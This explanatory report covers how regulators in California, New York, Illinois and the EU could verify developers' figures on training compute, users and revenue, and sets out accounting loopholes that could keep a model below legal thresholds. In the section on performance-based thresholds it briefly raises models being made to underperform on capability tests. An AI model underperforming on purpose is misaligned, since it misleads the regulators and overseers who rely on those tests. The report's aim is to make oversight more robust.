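# Verifying what AI developers report about their compute, deployment and incidents

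## What AI developers must report, and why the figures need checking

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build large AI models and sell access to them. Since 2025, governments in the United States and Europe have passed or begun to apply laws that require these companies to report how they assess a model's dangers, what has gone wrong with it and, in Europe, how much computing went into it. Most of the information behind these reports is in company records and machines that outsiders cannot see. Verification means checking whether the reports are true. Auditors have long verified company accounts, and accredited firms verify the greenhouse-gas emissions that power stations and factories report, but verification hardly exists yet for AI.

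### Compute, chips and the language of assurance

Developers train a model by running a huge quantity of data through a program and adjusting the program's internal numbers, called weights, until the output is good. They then serve the finished model, which means running it to answer users. Training and serving both consist of arithmetic, which is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to produce it, and that total depends on the rule for which steps count.

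The work runs on accelerators, or AI chips: processors built for this kind of arithmetic. A chip rarely sustains its peak speed, because it spends part of its time waiting for data or for other chips. The share of peak speed that it does achieve is its utilisation. Take an invented firm, the example developer, with 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40% utilisation. It trains one model a year. Together its chips perform

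100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second.

A training run on all of the chips would pass 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws, after about 29 days. A year of training would use about 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP. But the same chips can also serve users, so the amount of compute used for training can't be worked out from the number of chips alone.

Most of the terms used in checking reports come from financial audit. A verifier is whoever checks a report, whether a public inspector, a private auditor or an accredited body. Third-party assurance is an independent verifier's signed opinion on whether a report is accurate, and it can be limited or reasonable. For limited assurance, the verifier asks questions, looks for inconsistent figures, and concludes that it found nothing wrong. Reasonable assurance requires much more testing of the underlying records, enough for the verifier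 to state that the report is right, though not with certainty.

Verifiers don't investigate every rounding difference, so the parties need a materiality threshold, which is the size of error above which a report counts as misstated. If the threshold is 5%, a report of 1.94 × 10^26 FLOP for a run that used 2 × 10^26 passes, because it is only 3% too low. The same 3% error matters more for a run of 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, because it puts the reported figure below the legal threshold. Completeness is a separate property, and means that the report includes everything it should. For example, a report that accurately describes ten incidents is incomplete if there were eleven.

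### Who must report what, and to whom

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it, and amendments in March 2026 brought it into line with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which goes further than the other two by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

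The three laws share their main definitions. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Large frontier developers have heavier duties, which mainly concern catastrophic risk. This is roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

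| Law | Who receives the reports | What the developer must supply | Training compute figure | User figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The public; the Office of Emergency Services | Safety framework, transparency report for each new model, summaries of risk from internal use, critical safety incidents | Not required | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | The same, plus a statement of identity, ownership and contacts | Not required, but the office may add reporting duties | Not required, but the office may add reporting duties |
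| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | The public; the state emergency management agency and the attorney general | The same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Not among the listed contents | Not among the listed contents |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office; the public for training-data summaries | Technical documentation, notice of models with systemic risk, serious incidents, training-data summaries | Required in the technical documentation | Not in the standard documentation |

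The transparency report requires less disclosure than its name suggests. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. An incident report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether internal use was involved. Neither report is required to include figures for FLOP, users or revenue.

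Compute and revenue determine whether the laws apply to a company, but the company calculates both itself and files neither figure. The California Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by January 2027, considering, among other things, whether parties other than the developer could verify who is covered. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the new office prescribe what goes into the ownership statement and consider further reporting requirements by regulation, so the office could ask for compute or user figures without a new statute. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the state agency similar discretion over that state's disclosure statement. It also requires machine-readable risk summaries "to facilitate verification of model claims", which makes the claims easier to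 compare but provides no evidence for them.

Outsiders can do little to fill the gap. All three states exempt incident reports and the summaries of internal-use risk from their public-records laws, and will publish only anonymised totals. A researcher who knows of an incident therefore cannot look up whether the developer reported it.

Annex XI of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document, among other things, the computing resources used in training (for example, the number of floating-point operations, or FLOP), the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. Providers must keep this documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that training compute above 10^23 FLOP helps to identify a general-purpose model, and that a provider must notify the Commission when it is developing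 one with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP. The Code of Practice that accompanies the Act is a voluntary way to show compliance, and providers may use other adequate means instead.

Even when the law requires developers to report a figure, they produce it themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examined compute thresholds in three jurisdictions, including the EU and the United States, and found that all of them rely on self-reporting. None of the jurisdictions had an independent technical way to confirm that a reported figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant training run.

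### The federal rule that stalled, and the bills of 2026

The United States came close to collecting compute figures nationally. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, proposed a reporting rule in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), under President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) explains that developers would have reported every quarter on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They would also have reported on fast-networked clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, including plans for the following six months. The example developer's 100,000 chips have a combined peak of exactly 10^20 operations per second,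 so they would have qualified if they formed a single fast-networked cluster.

Comments closed on 11 October 2024 and the rule went no further. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) described the executive order as "since-rescinded" in June 2025. FR Tracker (2024), a site that follows federal rulemaking, still lists the rule as proposed.

Congress has not replaced it. As of September 2026, no federal law generally obliged AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). Public companies must report cybersecurity incidents that are material to investors, but that rule would not cover an alarming result in an internal test. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* described three major proposals in Congress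 to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law as of 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in force. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is the most relevant to verification because it would put government evaluators inside the companies.

For now, the American approach is what Bommasani and colleagues called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, because they hold most of the expertise, while public bodies check their claims. The part that relies on companies is in force. For the checking, the report concludes that California must strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem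 and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### Reasons to misreport, in both directions

Whether a developer prefers to report a small or a large figure depends on who will read it. If a regulator's rules apply only above a threshold, the developer has an incentive to report a small one, and the strength of that incentive depends on how far the true figure is from the threshold. A developer whose run used 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP needs to hide only a tenth of it to escape the state laws, whereas the example developer, if it trained all year on every chip, would have to hide 92%. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at about six months. If the threshold stays where it is, the largest firms will soon be too far above it for slight under-reporting to help them, and the temptation will shift to companies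 just reaching the frontier. The incentive to leave out incidents doesn't depend on distance from a threshold, because each omission spares a developer of any size some scrutiny.

Investors and customers give companies the opposite incentive, to overstate their figures. A company raising money benefits from reporting many users or high revenue, and one near the $500 million threshold could want its revenue to look large to investors and small to the state. The law firm Cooley (2026) warns that a company whose regulatory filings conflict with its securities filings, earnings calls, investor decks or marketing risks liability under AI-specific statutes and under securities, fraud or consumer law. Comparing the regulatory filings with these other statements is also an easy first test for a verifier.

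*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) concedes that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if nobody outside can check, but considers the incentives to mislead weak and points to the safety framework that SB 53 makes developers publish. This is reassuring where outsiders can compare a developer's statements with its published framework, but much less so for compute totals, which no American state collects. *Don't Trust the Process* argues that developers racing one another may be tempted to misrepresent how well their systems perform, and that limited outside access makes this easier. Developers commonly justify limiting access by citing trade secrecy, privacy or security. Both papers reason from incentives, and neither measures how often developers report falsely.

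### How many public claims can anyone check?

Two studies at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, measured whether an outsider could check what developers already publish. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* used a six-field rubric to score whether 61 claims, drawn from 16 public documents by 12 model creators, came with enough information to validate them. Only 21% were directly verifiable. The usual obstacles were ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test procedure, and lack of access to the setting in which the developer ran the test. Chaudhury presents the work as a proof of concept, and the sample is small, so a standard 95% interval around the 21% figure runs from about 13% to 33%.

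Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* examined a larger set of 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. They came from 68 model cards (pages that describe models) on the hosting site Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project. On a three-point scale aligned with OECD policy, 38.1% of the claims were well supported (interval 33.5% to 42.8%) and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

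The two percentages measure different things, since one study assessed whether a reader could reproduce a claim and the other assessed how well the evidence supported it. Mahule's sample also extends beyond frontier developers, because anyone can post a model card on Hugging Face and outside evaluators write the HELM reports. Neither study shows that the remaining claims are false, and neither was designed to test reported compute, users or incidents. They do show that publication alone gives a reader little basis for checking a claim. A reporting rule could remove some of the obstacles Chaudhury found, such as vague wording and missing procedures. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that existing privacy and consumer agencies probably lack the expertise to investigate misleading disclosures about training data, and that a law should not require disclosures that are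 impossible to verify unless it also creates the means to verify them.

### Error, lie, omission and favourable definition

A wrong figure can come about in four ways, and a check that catches one of them may be useless against another.

Plain errors are the easiest problem to detect. Suppose someone at the example developer multiplies the chips' running time by their peak speed and forgets to account for utilisation. The compute figure comes out 2.5 times too high, and a verifier with access to the logs finds the mistake by redoing the calculation.

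Recalculating a figure from the company's logs won't reveal a lie if the company has altered the logs too. The verifier then needs evidence the company doesn't control, such as a supplier's invoices, electricity meter readings or an employee's account. Even proving the figure wrong may not be enough to show that the company broke the law. The three state laws forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk and its management and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. A false compute total would be covered only if it amounted to a statement on one of those subjects, and the laws excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

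A report can omit a training run or an incident even if every figure in it is correct. Tracing the report's entries back to the records will not reveal the omission, because the missing item has no entry. The verifier has to start from other evidence, such as a list of chips or a file of customer complaints, and check whether the report accounts for it. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Commission's research centre, makes a similar distinction between declared and undeclared training runs when it discusses verification. Omissions are easy to spot when outsiders can see what should have been reported, but they cannot see secret training runs. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted the training-data summaries that the EU Act requires, and the group could estimate how many models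 lacked one because the models were public.

A figure based on a favourable definition is harder to call wrong, because the company chooses a rule that makes the number small, or large, and then applies it correctly. The state laws count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (further training that rewards good answers) or other material modification. They do not specify whether to count runs that a developer started and abandoned on the way to the final model, so two honest companies could report quite different totals for the same work. Recalculating by the company's method only reproduces its number, and every record behind that number may be genuine. The rule therefore has to be set before the reporting period begins, in enough detail that the developer and the verifier, working separately, would arrive at the same figure.

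## Defining training compute so that it can be checked

The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, point out that this figure left out the cost of training R1, a more powerful DeepSeek model from which V3 had partly learned. The figure may be right for what it covers, but anyone who takes it for the full cost of building such a model is badly misled. Compute figures can mislead in the same way, so a definition of training compute has to specify how developers calculate the total and which work they include.

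### Two ways to calculate the total

One calculation starts from the model. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every parameter (another name for a weight) takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass through the model costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. In training, the program then works backwards to find out how to adjust each parameter, which costs about 4 more. Together:

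training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The example developer's model has 2 × 10^11 active parameters, and its main training run, called pre-training, uses 5 × 10^13 tokens. The run therefore takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

The formula uses "active" parameters because sparse models use only some of their parameters for each token. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, count only the active ones, since the rest aren't used in the arithmetic. If a model uses a tenth of its parameters for each token, putting the full parameter count into the formula overstates training compute by a factor of ten.

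The other calculation starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

The example developer's 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so they take 1.5 million seconds, a little over 17 days, to reach 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out both formulas and let developers choose. SB 53 does not specify a method.

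Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of real estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. For a model near a legal threshold, that difference is enough to decide whether the law applies. For example, one method might give 8 × 10^25 FLOP and the other 1.12 × 10^26.

Some of the gap arises because the 6 is an approximation that leaves out attention, a part of the arithmetic that grows with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, the short formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25. The difference would be larger for a model that trained mainly on very long documents.

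Training compute is harder to count for reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and then learns from their scores. The hardware formula includes both steps, but a count based only on the learning step misses the compute used to produce the answers. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and only 10^11 to learn from it.

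The hardware formula can also give a wrong total, because peak speed depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Chips typically run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A developer that trains in 8 bits but enters the 16-bit peak speed can report half the true total.

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates, so that a large gap alerts the regulator to an error or omission. This only works if the two estimates are independent, and often they aren't. Developers commonly measure utilisation as the tokens per second that a run achieved, divided by the tokens per second that the chips could have processed at peak speed. They calculate that maximum as chips × peak speed ÷ (6 × parameters). Substituting this into the hardware formula cancels out the chips, peak speed and time, leaving 6 × parameters × tokens. A developer that understated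 its parameters would then get the same wrong answer from both estimates. For the estimates to check each other, utilisation has to be measured without relying on the parameter count, for example with counters on the chips.

### One model, four totals

Besides pre-training its model, the example developer used 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, 2.0 × 10^25 for generating synthetic data (training text written by a model) and 4.0 × 10^25 for runs that it abandoned during development.

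| What the developer counts | FLOP added | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.0 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^25 | No |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 2.5 × 10^25 | 8.5 × 10^25 | No |
| Plus synthetic-data generation | 2.0 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Plus abandoned runs | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.45 × 10^26 | Yes |

Every row describes the same model and the same work to develop it. The totals differ only in which compute is counted, but the largest is 2.4 times the smallest, and that choice determines whether the model crosses the threshold.

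The most natural reading of SB 53 gives a total of 8.5 × 10^25. The statute, in AGORA's copy, mentions reinforcement learning but not synthetic data or abandoned runs. The example developer could conclude in good faith that its model isn't a frontier model. A regulator could reply that generating the synthetic data was part of the training run, but the definition doesn't clearly support either position.

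Under the European Commission's guidelines the total is 1.05 × 10^26, because they count private synthetic data. Europe's threshold for systemic risk is 10^25, so the model exceeds it on any of the four counts, and the choice of definition affects only the figure in the developer's documentation. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 to keep the number of covered models manageable. The model would then exceed it by 5%, and only because the guidelines count its synthetic data.

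### Where the rules leave gaps

| Disputed item | SB 53 | European Commission's guidelines | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts both | Count both | Which other modifications are "material" under SB 53 |
| Synthetic data | No rule | Count generation, including rejected samples, unless the data is public | Whether a developer can publish data to lower its total |
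| Distillation from a larger model | No rule | Leave out the larger model's training | Whether the smaller model is legally a new model |
| Discarded runs | No rule | Leave out work that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans" | How to treat several complete runs when the developer keeps the best |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Counts "integer or floating-point operations" | Count every operation equally | Whether SB 53 allows a discount for low precision |
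| Merged models | No rule, unless merging is a "material modification" | Add the compute behind the combined weights | Whether compute that the models share counts once or twice |
| Work split between affiliates | Pools revenue but not, expressly, compute | Include work done on the provider's behalf | Whether affiliates can each stay below the SB 53 threshold |

**Fine-tuning by another company.** The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that limit is a third of 1.05 × 10^26, or 3.5 × 10^25. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. So when a developer keeps its compute secret, companies that build on its model can face a limit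 ten times lower.

**Synthetic data.** Suppose a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The European Commission counts the compute for all 100, because the developer had to generate them all to find the best 10. If the example developer kept one sample in ten and counted only those, its compute for synthetic data would fall from 2.0 × 10^25 to 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model's total would fall below 10^26.

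The exemption for public data is easier to exploit. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because it may be indistinguishable from other public text, but the wording also covers data that the developer published itself. The example developer could bring its total down to 8.5 × 10^25 by releasing its dataset. Casper and colleagues suggest closing this loophole by counting anything the same developer released shortly before the project began, for example within six months. Erben and colleagues would exclude reusable synthetic data, because auditors struggle to tell whether a dataset contains any and which model wrote it. They concede that this fits poorly with the EU AI Act, whose recital 111 lists synthetic-data generation among the activities that count.

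In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The European Commission leaves out the teacher's training compute, so a very capable student could have a low total. But it also treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, citing distillation as one reason. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's commentary, takes the guidelines to mean that the original model's compute carries over to distilled versions. Both readings have some support in the text, and a developer near the threshold will prefer the one that gives the smaller number.

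**Discarded runs.** If a developer starts the final run from weights saved during an abandoned run, European rules count the compute used to produce those weights. They don't count an abandoned run from which engineers only learned that a setting didn't work. A verifier can check this by tracing where the final run's starting weights came from. It is less clear what to count when a developer trains several complete models and releases the best, though Casper and colleagues would count them all.

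**Low-precision arithmetic.** Erben and colleagues discuss an experimental design that replaces most multiplications with much simpler one-bit operations, and suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall as low as 0.16. This would reduce the example model's pre-training compute from 6.0 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. However, they derive the 0.16 from energy use, so it reflects how much energy the operations use rather than how many the chips perform. The European Commission's rule of counting every operation equally prevents this kind of reduction. SB 53 includes integer operations, which helps, but has no explicit rule on precision.

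**Merged models.** The example developer might make two versions of its model from the same pre-training run, give each 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, and average their weights. Counting the shared pre-training once gives 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP, and counting it twice gives 1.70 × 10^26. Erben and colleagues would count it once, which is sensible because the chips did that work only once. If a developer assembles a sparse model from ten separate models of 10^25 FLOP each, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, for practicality, though they admit that developers could hide compute this way. The European Commission's rule would count all ten, giving 10^26 FLOP.

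SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue toward the $500 million test, but it defines a frontier developer as a "person" that has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. Suppose the example developer did the pre-training, and a sister company did the reinforcement learning and generated the synthetic data. Even if the compute for synthetic data counts, one company used 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP and the other 4.5 × 10^25, so neither passes the threshold alone. On a literal reading, their model would be a frontier model, but neither company would be a frontier developer. A court might well reject that reading, because the statute adds the compute for later modifications to that of the original run, but a sentence in the statute pooling affiliates' compute would remove the ambiguity.

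California can't add that sentence by regulation. As the Future of Privacy Forum explains, earlier drafts of SB 53 let the attorney general change the definitions, but the final law leaves that to the legislature. The European Commission can revise its guidelines, but they don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

### Counting everything, line by line

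Casper and colleagues propose seven principles that would close many of these gaps:

1. Count all the compute and technical costs that a project uses, including teacher models and discarded runs.
2. Leave out resources that others have made freely available.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
4. Allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
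6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute.
7. Update the thresholds and the accounting rules regularly.

On the first principle, the example model's total is 1.45 × 10^26, which makes it much harder to get below the threshold by reclassifying a little work. If a regulator combined the exemption for safety work with the European count of 1.05 × 10^26, the developer could label a quarter of its reinforcement learning as safety training and report just under 9.9 × 10^25. Starting from 1.45 × 10^26, it would have to exempt more than 4.5 × 10^25, which is more than it used for all its reinforcement learning.

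Casper and colleagues want the exemption so that developers aren't penalised for making models safer, and they would require a rigorous justification for each use. Erben and colleagues advise against it because safety training often improves capabilities too, and the two are hard to separate. Erben and colleagues have the better argument for verification. A log can show that a training job ran and how long it took, but the verifier would have to judge what the developer was trying to achieve.

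The separate cost threshold deals with a different kind of avoidance. The example developer could pay people to write its extra training data instead of generating it, which would reduce the total on the European count to 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP without necessarily making the model less capable. The payments would still appear in the company's accounts and could count toward the cost threshold.

The principles work less well when several models benefit from the same research. If the abandoned runs also helped the developer build its next model, it could count the full 4.0 × 10^25 toward both models or split it evenly, which would lower this model's total to 1.25 × 10^26. Casper and colleagues accept that some such ambiguity is inevitable. A standard based on their principles would still need an allocation rule.

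They also criticise the accounting guidelines of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for leaving out discarded branches and recomputation, in which chips repeat a calculation to save memory. They regard both exclusions as loopholes, but the European Commission adopted similar exclusions a few months later. On these points, its count is therefore closer to the industry's than to Casper's.

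Every exclusion also makes the figure harder to check. Hardware records include everything that ran on the chips, but they don't necessarily show which technique was used. Erben and colleagues therefore advise regulators not to exclude particular techniques, although their own framework leaves out discarded runs and reusable synthetic data. To save paperwork, they would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor items that together use less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for them. The example developer's synthetic-data generation is 19% of 1.05 × 10^26, so omitting it under this rule could take the model below the threshold. A broad count avoids disputes over what to exclude and is easier to reconcile with the total computation across the developer's fleet.

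Of the seven principles, itemised reporting would do the most to stop a true figure from misleading people. The example developer would file four lines, one each for pre-training, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and abandoned runs. Each line would give the parameters and tokens, the chips and dates, the source of the starting weights, and why the item is or is not included in the legal total. California could then add up two of the lines and the European Commission three, without new measurements. The Commission already requires a developer that notifies it of a model above the threshold to estimate the compute to two significant figures, with an error of up to 30% allowed, and to describe the method. It does not require the developer to list the compute it left out.

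### Does compute still indicate capability?

Lawmakers chose compute as a threshold because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. Erben and colleagues, who support compute thresholds, acknowledge that this link has weakened. Developers can now improve a model considerably after pre-training with little additional compute. One 1.3-billion-parameter model went from 45% to 68% on a standard set of mathematics problems after further training that used about 2% of its original compute. Some models also reason at length before answering, so part of their ability comes from compute used while serving users, which training totals don't include. And as algorithms improve, a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP corresponds to an increasingly capable model.

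The objection is strongest against using compute to predict what a particular model can do. Erben and colleagues agree that compute predicts performance on individual tasks poorly. They would still keep it as a measure because a large pre-training run still seems necessary for the most capable general models, and because developers have tended to use efficiency gains to build bigger models rather than to cut budgets. Across 231 language models, larger training runs were associated with better text prediction. Erben and colleagues would use a threshold only to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination, and would review the threshold twice a year. A capable model below the threshold could still face scrutiny, at least in Europe, where the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk regardless of its compute.

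This reply is persuasive for a first filter, but the filter must be updated regularly. Erben and colleagues suggest that verifiers investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. This test will become less reliable as the link between compute and performance weakens, because more of the models it flags will be efficient ones whose developers reported honestly.

The main alternative is to define the frontier by performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. This definition would catch a distilled model that a compute threshold missed, and a developer couldn't escape it by leaving out a training run. But someone would have to decide which tests measure the state of the art, and developers might deliberately make their models underperform on them. Also,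 nobody can test a model's performance until it exists, whereas a developer has to plan its compute before training begins.

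## Defining users, usage and revenue so that they can be checked

Deployment figures describe how many people use a model, how much it is used and how much money it earns. They depend on definitions even more than compute figures do, because each company decides who counts as a user. That choice can have legal effects, since Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists the numbers of registered business users and registered end-users among the criteria for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk. The word "registered" leaves out people who use a chatbot without logging in, and probably many who reach the model through another company's app.

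### What the common measures count

| Measure | What it counts | How a company can raise it without any more use |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly or monthly active users | Identifiers that show some activity within the period | Treat opening the app, or seeing an automatic summary, as activity |
| Accounts | Registrations | Keep dormant and duplicate accounts in the total |
| Paid seats | User licences that customers have bought | Include seats that nobody uses, or free trials |
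| Requests | Calls to the model | Split one task into many calls |
| Tokens processed | Text that the model reads and writes | Count the same text each time the model rereads it |
| Annualised revenue | Recent revenue, projected over a year | Choose a strong month, or include money that partners keep |

Counting requests or tokens avoids having to decide who counts as a person, but neither count tracks usefulness or reach very closely. Token counts also depend on whether text is counted again each time the model processes it. Suppose each exchange in a conversation adds 500 tokens, and the model processes the whole conversation each time. After ten exchanges the conversation contains 5,000 tokens, but the model has processed 500 × (1 + 2 + ... + 10) = 27,500. Either is a reasonable token count, but the second is 5.5 times the first.

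Users are also harder to count when an assistant is embedded in another product. If an office program shows an AI summary at the top of every document, the AI developer could count everyone who opens a document, or only those who ask the assistant something. The maker of the office program may count the same people as its own users, so a regulator who adds the two companies' figures would count them twice.

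### Three user counts from one week of logs

Suppose the example developer runs a chat assistant and also sells access to the model to companies that build it into their apps. Its logs for one week contain:

- 40 million accounts that signed in and sent a message;
- 15 million browser identifiers from which someone sent a message without logging in;
- 25 million user identifiers passed on by customers' apps;
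- 5 million automated agents, which are programs that use the model to carry out tasks without a person typing each request.

The developer also knows that software operates 2 million of the signed-in accounts and that another 4 million are second accounts of people it has already counted.

| Definition of a weekly user | Calculation (millions) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any active identifier | 40 + 15 + 25 + 5 | 85 million |
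| An account that signed in and sent a message | 40 | 40 million |
| A person who signed in and sent a message | 40 − 2 − 4 | 34 million |

The largest count is 2.5 times the smallest. An auditor could reproduce all three from the logs, but none of them measures how many people used the model. That number could be anywhere from 34 million, if everyone behind the browser and app identifiers also has an account, to 74 million (34 + 15 + 25), if they are all different people without accounts. The auditor can't narrow this range using the logs, because they don't link a person's account to the same person's use of a customer's app.

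The figure also depends on the period it covers. Suppose that 30 million of the 40 million accounts come back every week, while the other 10 million are different accounts in each of four weeks. The service then has 40 million weekly active accounts and 30 + (4 × 10) = 70 million over the four weeks. A company that switches from publishing the weekly figure to the monthly one can appear to have grown by 75% without gaining any users.

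### Counting errors at Twitter and Facebook

Large companies with experienced finance departments have got such figures wrong for years at a time. Twitter's main measure was "monetizable" daily active usage, which counted accounts that logged in on a given day through its website, its paid products or apps that could show advertisements. In March 2019 it let people link several accounts and switch between them. From then on, whenever someone used their main account, Twitter counted all the linked accounts as active too. Twitter (2022) disclosed the error in its results for the first quarter of 2022 and cut the figure for the last quarter of 2021 from 216.6 million to 214.7 million.

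The overcount was just below 1% of the total (The Irish Times, *Twitter admits overstating audience figures for three years*, 2022). It hardly affected the growth rate over 2021, which was 12.6% on the old figures and 12.5% on the new. The error ran for twelve quarters, but Twitter could recalculate only the last five because of its data-retention policies. For the other seven, it estimated that the error was probably no larger.

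A bigger uncertainty remained in the corrected figures. Twitter estimated, from a sample of accounts that it reviewed itself, that fewer than 5% of its 229.0 million daily users in early 2022 were false or spam accounts. Five per cent would be about 11.5 million accounts, or six times the linking error. Twitter said that the estimate involved "significant judgment". In reply to questions from the US securities regulator, it said that it had left further detail about the sampling out of its filings because it did not consider that detail material to investors, but a verifier would need it. Even with every spam account removed, the figure would not have been a number of people, because Twitter deliberately counted one person's three accounts as three users and an account shared by an office as one.

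In September 2016, news broke that Facebook had for two years miscalculated the average video watching time it reported to advertisers. It had divided the total watching time by the number of "views", which counted only plays of at least three seconds. According to Facebook's apology, quoted in Rappler's *Facebook apologizes for video metric miscalculation*, it should have divided by the number of people who played the video at all.

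If 100 people play a ten-second advertisement, and 60 watch to the end while 40 leave after one second, the total watching time is 640 seconds. The average is 6.4 seconds across all 100 plays, but dividing by only the 60 plays counted as views gives 10.7 seconds, which is longer than the advertisement. In Marketplace's *Facebook miscalculated video numbers for two years* (2016), the head of a social media agency described a similar result. A restaurant's advertisement showed an average view of 100%, which she doubted was mathematically possible.

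Facebook first disclosed the problem in its help centre for advertisers, several weeks before the press reported it. By the time of those reports, it had announced that it would count all plays and rename the measure "average watch time" (Fortune, 2016). It revealed that the average had been 60% to 80% too high only after large advertising agencies pressed for details, according to Tubefilter (2016), citing *The Wall Street Journal*. An error of that size implies that roughly 38% to 44% of plays ended within three seconds.

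The two errors require different checks. Twitter's method didn't match its definition, so a verifier who checked a sample of "active" accounts for logins would have found some without any. Facebook applied its formula consistently, so recalculating the average would not have exposed the error. A verifier would have had to check whether the formula measured what the metric's name described.

### Annualised revenue and sales through partners

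Annualised revenue is a projection, which Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati define in *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Doubles to $3.4 Billion Since Late 2023* as the past month's revenue multiplied by 12. For a company that is growing quickly, it can be far higher than the revenue of any year so far. For example, a developer whose monthly revenue rises steadily from $5 million in January to $60 million in December can then tell investors that its annualised revenue is $720 million. Its revenue for the calendar year is $390 million, which is below the $500 million threshold in the state laws.

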